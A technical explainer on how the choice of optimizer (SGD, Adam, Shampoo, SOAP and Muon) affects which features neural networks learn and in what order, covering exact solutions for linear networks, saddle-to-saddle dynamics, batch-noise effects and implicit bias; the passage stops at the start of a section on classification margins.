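# How the choice of optimizer changes which features neural networks learn, and in what order

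## What SGD, Adam, Shampoo and Muon do to a gradient

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the outputs are good. The optimizer is the rule that sets each step. Practitioners usually choose one from a short list of defaults, and researchers have mostly compared optimizers by speed, as Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) point out in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. But a large network can fit the same data in many ways, so two optimizers can lead the same architecture to different solutions, or to similar solutions through different intermediate stages.

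The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a language model, it is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The gradient lists, for every weight, how quickly the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Computing it over all the training data at every step would be too slow, so in practice each step makes a noisy estimate from a small random sample, called a batch.

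Most of a network's weights are in matrices. Each layer receives a list of numbers that describes the input (the representation, or the activations), multiplies it by a weight matrix, and passes the result on. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in these numbers and uses, such as the presence of an edge in an image or the language of a sentence.

The gradient for a weight matrix is a matrix of the same shape and, like any matrix, can be written as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece maps one direction in the incoming list to one direction in the outgoing list and multiplies it by a positive number, the singular value. The incoming directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the outgoing ones. In symbols, G = UΣVᵀ, where V holds the incoming directions, U the outgoing ones and Σ the singular values. In theoretical work on linear models, a feature is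 one such piece of the relation between inputs and outputs.

The 2×2 gradient with rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05) maps (1, 1) to (10, 10) and (1, −1) to (0.1, −0.1). So its singular values are 10 and 0.1, and its two singular directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes. The strong direction can represent a pattern that nearly every example in the batch contains, and the weak one a pattern that few contain.

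### SGD and momentum

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights straight against the gradient:

W ← W − ηG

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number. Gradient descent (GD) uses the same rule with the gradient of the full dataset. In the example, a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weights by 0.1 along the strong direction and by 0.001 along the weak one, so the step has the same 100:1 imbalance as the gradient. Raising the learning rate to speed up the weak direction doesn't help much, because the weights soon overshoot along the strong one.

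Most practical versions add momentum. They keep a running sum M ← βM + G, with β often around 0.9, and step along M. This smooths the noise between batches. If the gradient stays constant and β is 0.9, M grows to ten times G in both directions, so the ratio between the two directions is still 100:1.

### Adam

Adam works on each weight separately. For every entry g of the gradient it keeps a running average m of g and another, v, of g²:

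m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. AdamW, the version in common use, also applies weight decay separately from the gradient, multiplying each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step.

Without averaging, Adam's m is g and √v is the absolute value of g, so the step is the sign of each gradient entry times the learning rate. Adam's first step is also this sign step, up to ε. After that, the averages affect the step size. A weight whose gradient stays at 0.001 still moves by about the learning rate each step, while one whose gradient flips between +1 and −1 hardly moves, because m is near zero and v is near 1.

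All four entries of the example are positive, so every entry of the sign step is 1. That matrix has singular values 2 and 0, so the weak direction receives no update, which is less than it receives under SGD.

If the same two directions lie along the axes instead, the gradient has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sign step then has 1 and 1 on the diagonal, so it moves both directions equally. When both pairs of directions are tilted by an angle θ from the axes, the sign step moves the weak direction by 1 − sin 2θ, which is one half at 15 degrees and zero at 45. It also adds cross terms that send the strong input direction to the weak output direction. What Adam does to a weak feature therefore depends on how the feature lies relative to the layer's coordinates. SGD doesn't have this dependence, because its step rotates with the coordinates. This is one reason researchers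 suspect Adam as a cause of outlier features, which are single coordinates of the activations that grow far larger than the others.

### Shampoo and SOAP

Shampoo rescales the gradient with whole matrices instead of entry by entry. For each weight matrix it accumulates one statistic for the rows and one for the columns:

L ← L + GGᵀ

R ← R + GᵀG

W ← W − η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

In practice people usually replace these sums by running averages. The fourth roots look odd until one takes the accumulation away. With only the current gradient in the statistics, L is GGᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ, and its inverse fourth root is UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ. The matrix R gives VΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ in the same way. Multiply out, and the step is

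UΣ^(−1/2) · Σ · Σ^(−1/2)Vᵀ = UVᵀ

Shampoo cancels the singular values. In the example, it multiplies the strong direction by 0.316 on each side, giving 0.316 × 10 × 0.316 = 1, and the weak direction by 3.16 on each side, giving 3.16 × 0.1 × 3.16 = 1. Here UVᵀ is the identity matrix, so the update moves the weights equally far in both directions.

When Shampoo accumulates gradient statistics, its step also depends on past gradients. If the singular directions stay fixed, the step along each one is its current singular value divided by the square root of the sum of its squared singular values so far. Suppose the strong direction has a singular value of 10 for 99 steps and then drops to 0.1, while the weak direction has a singular value of 0.1 throughout. A rule without memory would then treat the two directions alike, but Shampoo's step at that point is about 0.001 along the formerly strong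 direction and 0.1 along the weak one, which is 100 times larger.

SOAP combines Shampoo with Adam. It takes the principal directions (the eigenvectors) of L and R, rotates the gradient into those axes, runs Adam there, and rotates the result back:

G′ = Q_LᵀGQ_R

W ← W − η Q_L · Adam(G′) · Q_Rᵀ

Finding these directions takes a lot of computation, so implementations update them only periodically. In the example with no history, the rotated gradient is the axis-aligned one, with 10 and 0.1 on the diagonal. Adam equalizes these two entries, and rotating back gives UVᵀ again, so SOAP in effect runs Adam along axes where Adam works well.

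### Muon

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, goes to UVᵀ directly. It keeps ordinary momentum and then sets the singular values of the momentum matrix to 1:

M ← βM + G

W ← W − ηUVᵀ, where M = UΣVᵀ

Mathematicians call this operation orthogonalization. In the example, it gives the same equal step as Shampoo without accumulation. Spectral descent is Muon without momentum and with the orthogonalization computed exactly. Dragutinović and colleagues, like most other theorists, analyse this simplified rule instead of Muon.

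Computing U and V exactly at every step would be too slow, so Muon uses a Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. It first divides M by the root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

The post *Gram Newton-Schulz* explains that this leaves the directions U and V unchanged and applies the polynomial ax + bx³ + cx⁵ to each singular value x separately. The standard choice is five rounds with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. After the initial division, the example's singular values are about 1 and 0.01. The weak one then goes through 0.034, 0.118, 0.400 and 1.093 to 0.70. The strong one oscillates between 0.70 and 1.11 and also ends at about 0.70. Neither ends at 1 because Muon's developers picked the coefficients for speed and found that final values from roughly 0.7 to 1.3 did no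 harm.

Five rounds can't fully equalize very small singular values, because each round multiplies them by at most 3.44, for a total factor of about 485. A direction that starts at one ten-thousandth of the matrix's overall size finishes near 0.05, far below the others. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses ten rounds to train its large language model, eight with the standard coefficients and then two with (2, −1.5, 0.5), which settle the values at 1. On the 2×2 example, this schedule brings both singular values to within 0.0001 of 1.

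Orthogonalization also gives a weak direction the same strength whether it reflects a rare but real pattern or noise from one batch. The only filter is the momentum, which averages gradients over batches before orthogonalization.

### One family of rules

Adam and Shampoo were originally justified using convex optimization or approximations to the curvature of the loss. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) showed that, without averaging, each is steepest descent with its own way of measuring the size of a step.

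Steepest descent chooses the step ΔW that minimizes

⟨G, ΔW⟩ + (λ/2)‖ΔW‖²

The first term is the change in loss that the gradient predicts, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of G and ΔW. The second term penalizes the size of the step, with weight λ. The choice of norm ‖·‖, which measures that size, determines what kind of step results.

- With the Frobenius norm, the root of the sum of squared entries, the best step points along −G, as in gradient descent.
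- With the largest absolute entry as the norm, the best step is the sign step, Adam without averaging.
- With the spectral norm, the largest singular value, the best step points along −UVᵀ. This is Shampoo without accumulation, and Muon without momentum.

In this example, the best step of size 1 depends on the norm used to measure size. Under the Frobenius norm, moving along the weak direction leaves less room to move along the strong one, where a unit of movement lowers the loss 100 times as much, so the best step is almost entirely along the strong direction. The spectral norm counts only the step's largest singular value, so the step can move by 1 along both directions. The best step does so, because moving along the weak direction as well increases the predicted drop in loss from 10 to 10.1. The largest-entry norm similarly lets each weight move by the full amount, whatever the others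 do.

Bernstein and Newhouse give a reason to measure steps by the spectral norm in the simplest case, a linear model with squared error and inputs of a fixed length. The spectral norm is the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input, so limiting it limits how far a weight change can shift the layer's output on any example. They prove that the loss after a step is at most the loss predicted from the gradient plus a multiple of the step's squared spectral norm. Spectral descent minimizes this bound. They prove no such bound for deep networks, so the argument only makes the spectral norm a plausible choice there.

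The full solution of the steepest-descent problem also sets the length of the step, which for the spectral norm is the sum of the gradient's singular values divided by λ. Muon uses a preset learning rate instead, so it matches the solution only in direction. The match also leaves out averaging, which everyone uses when training. Bernstein and Newhouse describe the averages as a kind of smoothing and leave their exact role open, while *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) states that Adam as used in practice corresponds to no natural norm. A theorem about sign descent or spectral descent is therefore evidence about Adam or Muon only to the extent that averaging doesn't change the behavior the theorem describes, which has to be checked by experiment.

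### Who trains with Muon, and on which weights

People adopted Muon because it is fast. Jordan's *Muon optimizer* claims over 30% better sample efficiency for under 3% more running time. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, report that Muon is nearly twice as fast as Adam and SGD across a range of models. The overhead varies with the hardware and the batch size, and *Gram Newton-Schulz* reports that orthogonalization takes 2% to 17% of total training time.

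By 2026, developers were using Muon at the largest publicly documented scale. The Chinese company Moonshot trained *Kimi K2* (2025), a trillion-parameter model, on 15.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text) with a Muon variant named MuonClip. DeepSeek (2026) lists Muon among the main innovations of its V4 series, whose larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters. GLM-5 was also trained with Muon, and *Motif 3* (2026) names Muon as its primary optimizer throughout training. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot disclosed "Per-Head Muon" as one of the techniques behind Kimi K3, its 2.8-trillion-parameter model of 2026. The makers of these models all publish technical details, but Dragutinović and colleagues could cite only speculation about the rest of the industry.

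A network described as "trained with Muon" is nearly always trained with both Muon and Adam. Jordan uses Muon only for the matrices inside the network and AdamW for everything else: the embeddings (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers), the output head (the last matrix, which turns the final representation into a score for every possible next token) and all parameters that are not matrices. The documentation of Keras, a widely used programming library, gives the same instruction. *DeepSeek-V4* uses AdamW for the embeddings, the head, the normalization weights and a few small parameters specific to its architecture.

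Theory partly supports this split. Bernstein and Newhouse argue that an embedding table needs a different norm from a matrix that mixes many inputs, because each token selects a single row of the table. The output head uses AdamW mostly because it has worked better in practice. Neither choice is settled. *MuonIO* (2026) takes the split as its baseline and proposes a new rule for the embeddings and head, which it tests on models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026) includes both the usual split and a version that applies Muon to every matrix.

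Running two optimizers side by side requires matching their step sizes. For an n×m matrix, the entries of Muon's update UVᵀ are typically about 1/√max(n, m) in size, so they shrink as the matrix grows, while the entries of Adam's update stay roughly the same size. Moonshot's version of Muon, which PyTorch offers as an option, multiplies the step by 0.2·√max(n, m) so that Muon can reuse the learning rate and weight decay already tuned for AdamW.

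Under Muon, a transformer's attention scores, which determine how much one token draws on another, can grow without limit, so large runs often add a safeguard. *Kimi K2* and *Motif 3* scale down the responsible weights whenever a score passes a threshold, which Motif sets at 100 for its main training phase. *DeepSeek-V4* instead normalizes the vectors used to compute the scores. Comparing a production model trained with Muon to one trained with AdamW therefore never isolates the effect of the update rule. That requires experiments that hold the rest of the training recipe fixed.

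### Counting directions, and simplicity bias

Such experiments need a way to say how evenly a matrix spreads over its directions. The ordinary rank, the number of non-zero singular values, is useless here, since it is 2 for the example whether the weak direction stands at 0.1 or at 10. Effective rank is a continuous substitute. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and compute

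effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If k singular values are equal and the others zero, the result is exactly k. Some papers use squared singular values for the shares, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. Stable rank is a cruder measure, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square:

stable rank = Σσᵢ² / σ²max

| Step on the example gradient | Singular values | Effective rank | Stable rank |
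|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 10 and 0.1 | 1.06 | 1.0001 |
| Sign step, directions at 45° to the axes | 2 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign step, directions along the axes | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Shampoo without accumulation, exact Muon | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

The two measures can give very different values for the same matrix. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and nine of 1 has an effective rank of about 5.7 but a stable rank of only 1.09, because stable rank squares the singular values, so the nine small ones add little. Researchers apply both measures to weights, updates and representations. For representations, they stack the activations for many inputs into one matrix. In all three cases, a high value doesn't mean that the extra directions carry anything useful.

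Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions first, or to end with them. These are separate claims, since a network can pass through simple functions on its way to a complicated one. The meaning of "simple" varies with the setting. In linear models it means low rank, so a function that uses one direction is simpler than one that uses two. The example suggests how the optimizer can affect this bias. Under SGD the weights move 100 times faster along the strong direction, so early in training the network's function is close to one that uses the strong feature alone. Under Muon both features grow from the start, and the network never goes through that simpler stage. We can't tell from a single step whether this holds over a whole training run, because the gradient changes as the network learns, but some models can be solved exactly for the full course of training.

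## The order of learning in models that can be solved exactly

The simplest of these models is a network with two weight matrices and no nonlinearity between them. It computes ŷ = W₂W₁x, a linear function that a single matrix could also represent. Its training dynamics are still nonlinear, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the other. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves these dynamics for gradient descent and finds learning curves like those of ordinary networks, with long plateaus followed by sudden drops in the loss.

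### Splitting the network into modes

Take squared error as the loss, and suppose the inputs are white, meaning that every input direction has variance 1 and no two directions correlate. The loss then depends on the data only through C, the matrix of correlations between outputs and inputs. Up to a constant it equals ½‖W₂W₁ − C‖², and the gradients are

∇W₁ = W₂ᵀ(W₂W₁ − C)

∇W₂ = (W₂W₁ − C)W₁ᵀ

The singular value decomposition C = UΛVᵀ splits C into modes, which are the features of the linear model. A mode's singular value λ measures how strong that feature is in the data. Suppose also that the weights start out aligned with the modes and balanced between the layers, so that W₁ = DVᵀ and W₂ = UD with the same diagonal matrix D. The gradients then have this form too, so no step mixes two modes. A mode with entry d in each layer has strength θ = d² in the whole network, and the network has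 fully learned it when θ = λ.

Real inputs are not white, so the directions in which they vary need not match the modes of C, and the problem no longer splits so neatly. The alignment assumption is easier to defend because, as Dragutinović and colleagues point out, small random weights line up with the modes of C early in training under gradient descent.

### Gradient flow learns the strongest feature first

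Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For one mode, d grows at the rate d(λ − d²), so θ grows at twice θ(λ − θ). Absorbing the factor of 2 into the unit of time gives

dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ)

From a starting value θ₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

θ(t) = λ / (1 + (λ/θ₀ − 1)e^(−λt))

Early on, θ grows exponentially at rate λ. It reaches half of its target at time ln(λ/θ₀ − 1)/λ. If a strong mode has λ = 4, a weak one has λ = 1, and both start at 0.001, the strong mode is halfway at ln(3999)/4 ≈ 2.07 and the weak one at ln(999) ≈ 6.91. Because the growth is exponential, this fourfold difference in strength separates the modes almost completely: when the strong mode has reached 99% of its target, the weak one has reached 2.4%. For a while, the network computes a nearly rank-one function. The equation alone therefore produces a simplicity bias in the path of training.

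Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on networks that don't meet its assumptions. Using 32 items whose properties came from a branching tree, they trained a linear network that started from small random weights and a nonlinear network with tanh units. The formula approximated both networks' learning curves reasonably well, though the researchers warned that the match for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

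### Spectral descent grows every feature at the same rate

Spectral descent sets all the non-zero singular values of the gradient to 1. In the aligned network, this replaces each mode's gradient by its sign. So d grows at a constant rate until θ reaches λ, and in the same unit of time

dθ/dt = √θ · sign(λ − θ)

The square root of θ grows linearly at rate ½, whatever the value of λ. In the example, the two modes stay equal until time 1.94, when both reach 1. The weak mode is then complete, while the strong one keeps growing until time 3.94. The strong mode reaches half its final value at time 2(√2 − √0.001) ≈ 2.77, and the weak mode does so at 2(√0.5 − √0.001) ≈ 1.35.

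Under spectral descent, the weakest mode finishes first because it has the shortest way to go. Dragutinović and colleagues, who credit the result to Vasudeva and colleagues, state more generally that, from a tiny start, the time to learn a mode of strength λ is proportional to √λ under spectral descent and to 1/λ under gradient flow.

Only the order of the modes and the ratio of their times within each flow can be compared between gradient flow and spectral descent. The weak mode takes 3.3 times as long as the strong one to get halfway under gradient flow, and about half as long as the strong one under spectral descent. The times themselves don't show which method learns the strong mode faster. Gradient flow moves the weights by the gradient and spectral descent moves them by a fixed amount, so a unit of time means something different in each, and the learning rates that would convert time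 into training steps are free choices.

### Saddle points

The plateaus occur near saddle points, which are settings of the weights where the gradient is zero but some small change would still lower the loss. In the two-layer network, every combination of completed and absent modes is a saddle point, except the one with all modes complete. An absent mode has d = 0 in both layers, and each layer's gradient contains a factor of d from the other layer, so neither can start to grow.

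In the example, the part of the loss that training can remove is ½[(4 − θ₁)² + (1 − θ₂)²]. It starts near 8.5, because the network starts close to the saddle where both modes are absent. It drops to about 0.5 once the network has learned the strong mode, and stays there until the weak mode has grown enough to reduce it further. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Saxe and colleagues note that the landscape has no bad local minima, so gradient flow eventually escapes each saddle, but this can take a long time. Starting both modes at 0.000001 instead of 0.001 moves the halfway times to 3.80 and 13.8, which more than doubles the gap between them.

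Spectral descent avoids the plateaus because its speed doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. An initialization 1,000 times smaller delays it by only about 0.06 units of time. It also never approaches the saddle where the strong mode is fully learned and the weak one is absent, because the weak mode grows from the beginning. When both modes are at 1 in the example, the strong mode's gradient is still far from zero, so training doesn't slow down there.

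All this assumes exact orthogonalization, whereas Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration can leave very small singular values small. Long (2026), in *Finite Spectral Depth Controls Gaussian Entrance Rank*, worked out what difference this makes in a related model, a two-layer network with squared activations. One row of its weight matrix starts at a tiny size ε and the others at the even smaller size ε^b, with b above 1. Gradient flow first approaches a rank-one saddle. Long instead applies K rounds of an older, cubic version of the iteration, in which each round multiplies tiny singular values by 1.5. A second direction joins the first near the start of training only if

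1.5^K · λ₂/λ₁ > b

If the second direction is a quarter as strong as the first and b is 1.2, three rounds are too few and four are enough. This condition concerns only the start of the training path. For the rest, Long proves under a further condition that the path bypasses the saddle for every sufficiently large K, and constructs a task for which the threshold is four rounds. The theorem doesn't cover Muon's own coefficients, but Muon's five rounds amplify tiny singular values about as much as 15 cubic rounds would, so the approximation probably matters only for extremely weak directions.

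### Attention heads, one by one or all together

Dragutinović and colleagues extended the comparison to the attention layers of transformers. They analyse a single attention layer, without the usual softmax, on in-context linear regression. Each sequence contains N example pairs (x, y) with y = w·x, where w is a new random vector for every sequence. One more x follows, and the model has to predict its y. The layer has several parallel heads, each with a key vector, a query vector and a single number called its value.

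If each head starts out aligned with one direction of the inputs, its key, query and value have the same size v throughout training, and the head contributes v³ to the output. For long contexts, gradient flow gives

dv/dt = v²(λ² − λ³v³)

A head that starts at size ε stays on a plateau for about 1/(λ²ε) units of time, where λ is the variance of the inputs along the head's direction. With variances of 4 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the plateaus last about 6 and 100 units of time, so the model learns the higher-variance head long before the other.

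Under spectral descent, every v grows at rate 1 until it reaches λ^(−1/3). In the same example, the direction with more variance now finishes first, after 0.63 units of time, and the other finishes after 1. This is because a head needs less weight to handle larger inputs. The heads still grow at the same time, but their starting size no longer matters.

The theorem relies on more assumptions than the one for linear networks. It assumes that there are as many heads as input directions, and that spectral descent orthogonalizes matrices containing only the keys and queries that the task needs, collected from all heads. Leaving out the other weights changes the path of spectral descent, though the heads still grew together in simulations with the full matrices. Alignment is also harder to justify here, because spectral descent grows a head's vectors equally along all directions, whereas gradient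 descent pulls each head towards a single one.

In a simulation with 20 heads and only two input directions, gradient descent activated as many heads as the task required, while spectral descent activated all 20. Because of this result, Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether transformers trained with Muon spread related skills over separate heads.

### Different paths to balanced weights

A different order of learning can lead to the same result. In the two-layer network with white inputs, both flows end at the same function because each mode stops at its own λ. The weights could still differ, since any p and q with pq = 4 represent the strong mode equally well, whether they are 2 and 2 or 400 and 0.01. A balanced solution divides every mode equally between the two layers.

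Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, studied this question for Muon without momentum. Their problem is to find matrices P and Q whose product PQᵀ matches a target, which is the two-layer network under another name. They found that each optimizer keeps a different quantity constant:

- Gradient flow conserves PᵀP − QᵀQ, or p² − q² for a single mode.
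- Muon conserves √(PᵀP) − √(QᵀQ), or p − q for a single mode, once the weights have aligned.

Suppose p starts at 0.03 and q at 0.01. Gradient flow ends with both within about 0.0001 of 2, and Muon ends with p at 2.01 and q at 1.99. Both results are nearly balanced, and become more so as the starting weights shrink.

Rhee and colleagues also examined the alignment phase that exact solutions leave out. They calculated that if the hidden layer is wider than necessary, the misalignment between P and Q falls as 1/t⁴. If the hidden layer is too narrow to represent the whole target, the rate depends on the ratio s between neighbouring singular values. Misalignment with the target then falls as t^(−2(1 − 1/s)), so alignment stalls when two modes are almost equally strong. They derived these rates in toy models with one or two directions and found a close match in simulations of larger models, but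 did not prove the general case.

Muon's fixed step size makes it oscillate near the solution. Once a mode has been learned, any small remaining error still produces a full-sized step, so the mode overshoots and comes back indefinitely. Dragutinović and colleagues also saw these oscillations, and momentum didn't remove them. Lowering the learning rate does, and Rhee and colleagues show that halving it at every step is enough. Muon can't diverge in this problem however large the learning rate, while gradient descent diverges above a threshold. Rhee and colleagues used this to build a schedule with one tiny step, one very large step and then repeated halving, which aligned the weights of a 25×25 problem almost perfectly in the first two steps.

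They then dropped their simplifying assumptions one at a time. Replacing exact orthogonalization with ten rounds of the cubic Newton–Schulz iteration still led to balanced solutions. Another version used momentum and noisy gradients, estimated at each step from 64 random measurements of the target. In eight of the nine combinations of optimizer and matrix shape that they plot, smaller starting weights led to steadily smaller imbalance. The exception was noisy Muon on a rectangular 50-by-20 target, where the imbalance stayed large at every starting size. The loss still reached its floor, so the network had learned the right function, but with one layer too large and the other too small.

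Rhee and colleagues conjecture that p − q drifts because the two weight matrices receive the same signal, but one receives more noise when the target is not square. The noise would turn part of each orthogonalized step in useless directions, so the noisier matrix would grow more slowly. Under plain gradient descent, noise does not slow growth on average, because the step is proportional to the gradient.

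### Small batches bring the order back

Noise also affects the order of learning. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) showed in *From Parallel to Sequential* that with small enough batches, spectral descent learns strong features first after all.

Taking the sign of a noisy gradient discards its size in any single step, but the average sign over many steps is proportional to the true gradient. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the true gradient of a mode is 0.1. The noisy gradient is then positive in about 54% of steps and negative in 46%, so the average sign is 0.08. If the true gradient is 0.01, the average sign is 0.008.

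In the aligned two-layer network, Jacobs and Burkholz add Gaussian noise with variance σ²ℒ to each mode's gradient, where ℒ is the current loss. The average motion is

dθ/dt = √θ · erf((λ − θ) / √(2σ²ℒ))

The error function erf is S-shaped, close to a straight line near zero and flat at −1 and 1 further out. For strong noise only the straight part matters. After a change in the unit of time, this leaves

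dθ/dt = √θ(λ − θ)

θ(t) = λ tanh²(√λ·t/2 + artanh√(θ₀/λ))

The halfway times in the running example are now about 0.87 for the strong mode and 1.70 for the weak one, so the strong mode is again learned first.

| Flow | dθ/dt | Halfway, λ = 4 | Halfway, λ = 1 | Progress of the weak mode when the strong one is halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, 2 layers | θ(λ − θ) | 2.07 | 6.91 | 0.8% |
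| Spectral descent, exact gradients, 2 layers | √θ·sign(λ − θ) | 2.77 | 1.35 | 100% |
| Spectral descent, strong noise, 2 layers | √θ(λ − θ) | 0.87 | 1.70 | 19% |
| Spectral descent, strong noise, 20 layers | θ^0.95(λ − θ) | 1.81 | 5.80 | 1% |

In a two-layer network, noise restores the order in which the modes are learned but hardly any of the separation between them. When the strong mode has reached 99% of its target, the weak one is already at 83%, compared with 2.4% under gradient flow, so the network never computes a rank-one function. Adding layers restores more of the separation, because the equation for L layers, dθ/dt = θ^(1 − 1/L)(λ − θ), approaches that of two-layer gradient flow as L grows. The two are already close at 20 layers.

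The full formula with erf also covers weaker noise. When a mode's gradient is far above the noise, the average sign is close to 1 and the mode grows at Muon's uniform rate. When the gradient is far below the noise, the mode grows in proportion to its gradient. In a single training run, a network could therefore learn its strong features at the same rate but its weak features in order of strength. Changing the batch size moves the boundary between the two groups.

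Gradient noise has no comparable effect on SGD. Averaged over batches, the noisy gradient equals the true one, so the expected step is unchanged. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) simulates a six-layer linear network with five modes. The network learned the modes in descending order of strength under both gradient descent and SGD, and the noise only made each mode take longer to learn.

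The noise model is the weakest part of the theory. It assumes that the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction, and that it changes the size of each mode's gradient without rotating the modes into one another. Real batch noise has low rank, because a batch contains a limited number of examples. The variance must also shrink with the loss for the approximation to hold throughout training. The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian, though. Jacobs and Burkholz prove that the same result holds for any symmetric distribution that is smooth near zero, even one with infinite variance, because the sign operation limits the effect of extreme values.

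A test of the prediction used a 10×10 problem with five non-zero modes and 2,000 data points. With the full dataset at every step, spectral descent learned the five modes in parallel. With one random example per step, it learned them in sequence, with clearer delays than the smoothed equation predicts, perhaps because the equation leaves out the low rank of the noise. The sequence persisted with added momentum and with different learning rates.

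The result for momentum is hard to reconcile with a test by Rhee and colleagues. They trained on a target with 32 modes, estimating each gradient from four random measurements. Without momentum, noise held back the weak modes, as the theory predicts. The eight weakest singular values of P ended at 0.05 on average, compared with 0.61 with exact gradients. With momentum of 0.9, they ended at 0.70 on average, and the modes again grew uniformly.

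Both results may be right. If the noise is independent from step to step, momentum of 0.9 reduces it about as much as a batch 19 times larger would, so four measurements are equivalent to about 76. A single example per step leaves more noise for momentum to remove. On this reading, the order of learning depends on how much noise remains when Muon orthogonalizes, and batch size and momentum together determine that amount.

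### What happens in transformers

Jacobs and Burkholz also trained transformers with Muon at different batch sizes and measured the effective rank of the final weights. They expected small batches to favour simpler solutions and so produce lower ranks.

They trained DeiT-small, a vision model, on ImageNet photos with batches of 256 to 6,144 images. Smaller batches gave lower effective rank at all three learning rates they tried. From the smallest batch to the largest, effective rank rose by roughly 42% in the product of the query and key matrices, which determines how strongly parts of the image attend to one another. Larger batches also tended to lower accuracy. The two largest batch sizes had only one run each. Smaller models trained on the image sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 showed similar trends.

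The language model showed a much smaller effect. It was a Llama-type network with 162 million parameters, trained on 3.2 billion tokens, and its batch size varied only fourfold:

| Sequences per batch | Total effective rank, fixed learning rate | Total effective rank, scaled learning rate | Accuracy, fixed | Accuracy, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 42,928 | 42,928 | 40.79% | 40.79% |
| 512 | 43,040 | 42,952 | 40.48% | 40.71% |
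| 1,024 | 43,182 | 43,048 | 40.18% | 40.78% |

The total rises by 0.6% with a fixed learning rate, and by 0.3% when the learning rate grows in proportion to the batch size. The margins of error are below 20, so the increase is real, but such a small change seems unlikely to matter much. Accuracy also didn't change noticeably with the scaled learning rate.

These measurements are only indirect evidence for the theory, because they record the rank of the final weights, and a network can end at high rank whether it learned its features in sequence or together. All the transformer runs used Muon, so they can't show whether SGD or Adam would have produced the same trend.

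Part of the effect may also come from larger batches getting fewer training steps. The language runs used a fixed number of tokens, so the model took about 24,400 steps with the smallest batch and 6,104 with the largest. Random matrices have high effective rank, and fewer steps leave the weights closer to their random starting values. The CIFAR runs have the same problem because they used a fixed number of passes through the data. Scaling up the learning rate partly compensates for the missing steps, and it halved the effect in the language model. A better test would track individual features during training under several optimizers, with the number of steps held fixed.

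### Adam and the diagonal case

The equations above do not cover Adam. Dragutinović and colleagues explain that Adam updates each weight entry separately, which makes the singular values hard to track because the weights can rotate out of alignment with the modes even if they start aligned. As in the 2×2 example, whether Adam learns the features in sequence or in parallel depends on how they are oriented relative to the coordinates.

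The exception is a diagonal network, in which each layer multiplies every coordinate by its own weight. The modes then lie along the axes, and sign descent, which is Adam without averaging, follows exactly the same path as spectral descent. It therefore also grows all features at the same rate and avoids the saddles.

When gradients are noisy, Adam's averages have a similar effect to the smoothing in Muon. If a weight's gradient has true value g and noise of standard deviation s, then √v settles near √(g² + s²), and the average step is about g/√(g² + s²) times the learning rate. This ratio is roughly proportional to g when g is far below s, as in gradient descent, and close to 1 when g is far above s. The calculation treats each weight separately and ignores changes in g over time, but it gives a reason to expect that Adam's order of learning also depends on batch size.

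Jacobs and Burkholz used sign descent to train a 20-layer diagonal network to recover 100 coefficients from 40 examples. The true coefficients were 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 95 zeros. With fewer examples than coefficients, infinitely many solutions fit the data perfectly. Sign descent with exact gradients reached a low training loss but spread the weight over many coefficients and did not recover the true solution. With one example per step, or with artificial noise added to the exact gradient, it recovered the five nonzero coefficients. In a two-layer network, noise brought the solution closer to the true coefficients but did not fully recover them.

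Unlike in the earlier problems, the data here do not determine the solution, so the path of training affects which function the network learns. Jacobs and Burkholz derive that, from a tiny, balanced start, the smoothed flow selects the solution that fits the data with the smallest sum of |θ|^(1 + 1/L), where L is the number of layers. With two layers the exponent is 3/2, which favours sparse solutions only mildly. Adding layers lowers the exponent towards 1, which is the value for gradient flow and favours sparse solutions strongly.

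## Which solution each optimizer ends at

In the problem with 100 coefficients and 40 examples, many solutions fit the data, and the optimizer determined which one training reached, as it does in large networks. Researchers call an optimizer's tendency to reach certain solutions its implicit bias, because it comes from the update rule and not from any term in the loss.

Most of the theorems concern classification into two classes. The model computes a score f(x), whose sign gives the predicted class, and training minimizes the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), where the label y is 1 or −1. The data are separable if some linear classifier gets every training example right. In that case the loss of a linear model has no minimum, because doubling the weights of such a classifier doubles every score and lowers the loss. The weights grow forever, so only their direction can converge, and the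 predictions depend only on that direction.

### The margin depends on how one measures the weights

The margin of a linear classifier w is the score of its worst training example, divided by the size of the weights:

margin(w) = minᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ) / ‖w‖

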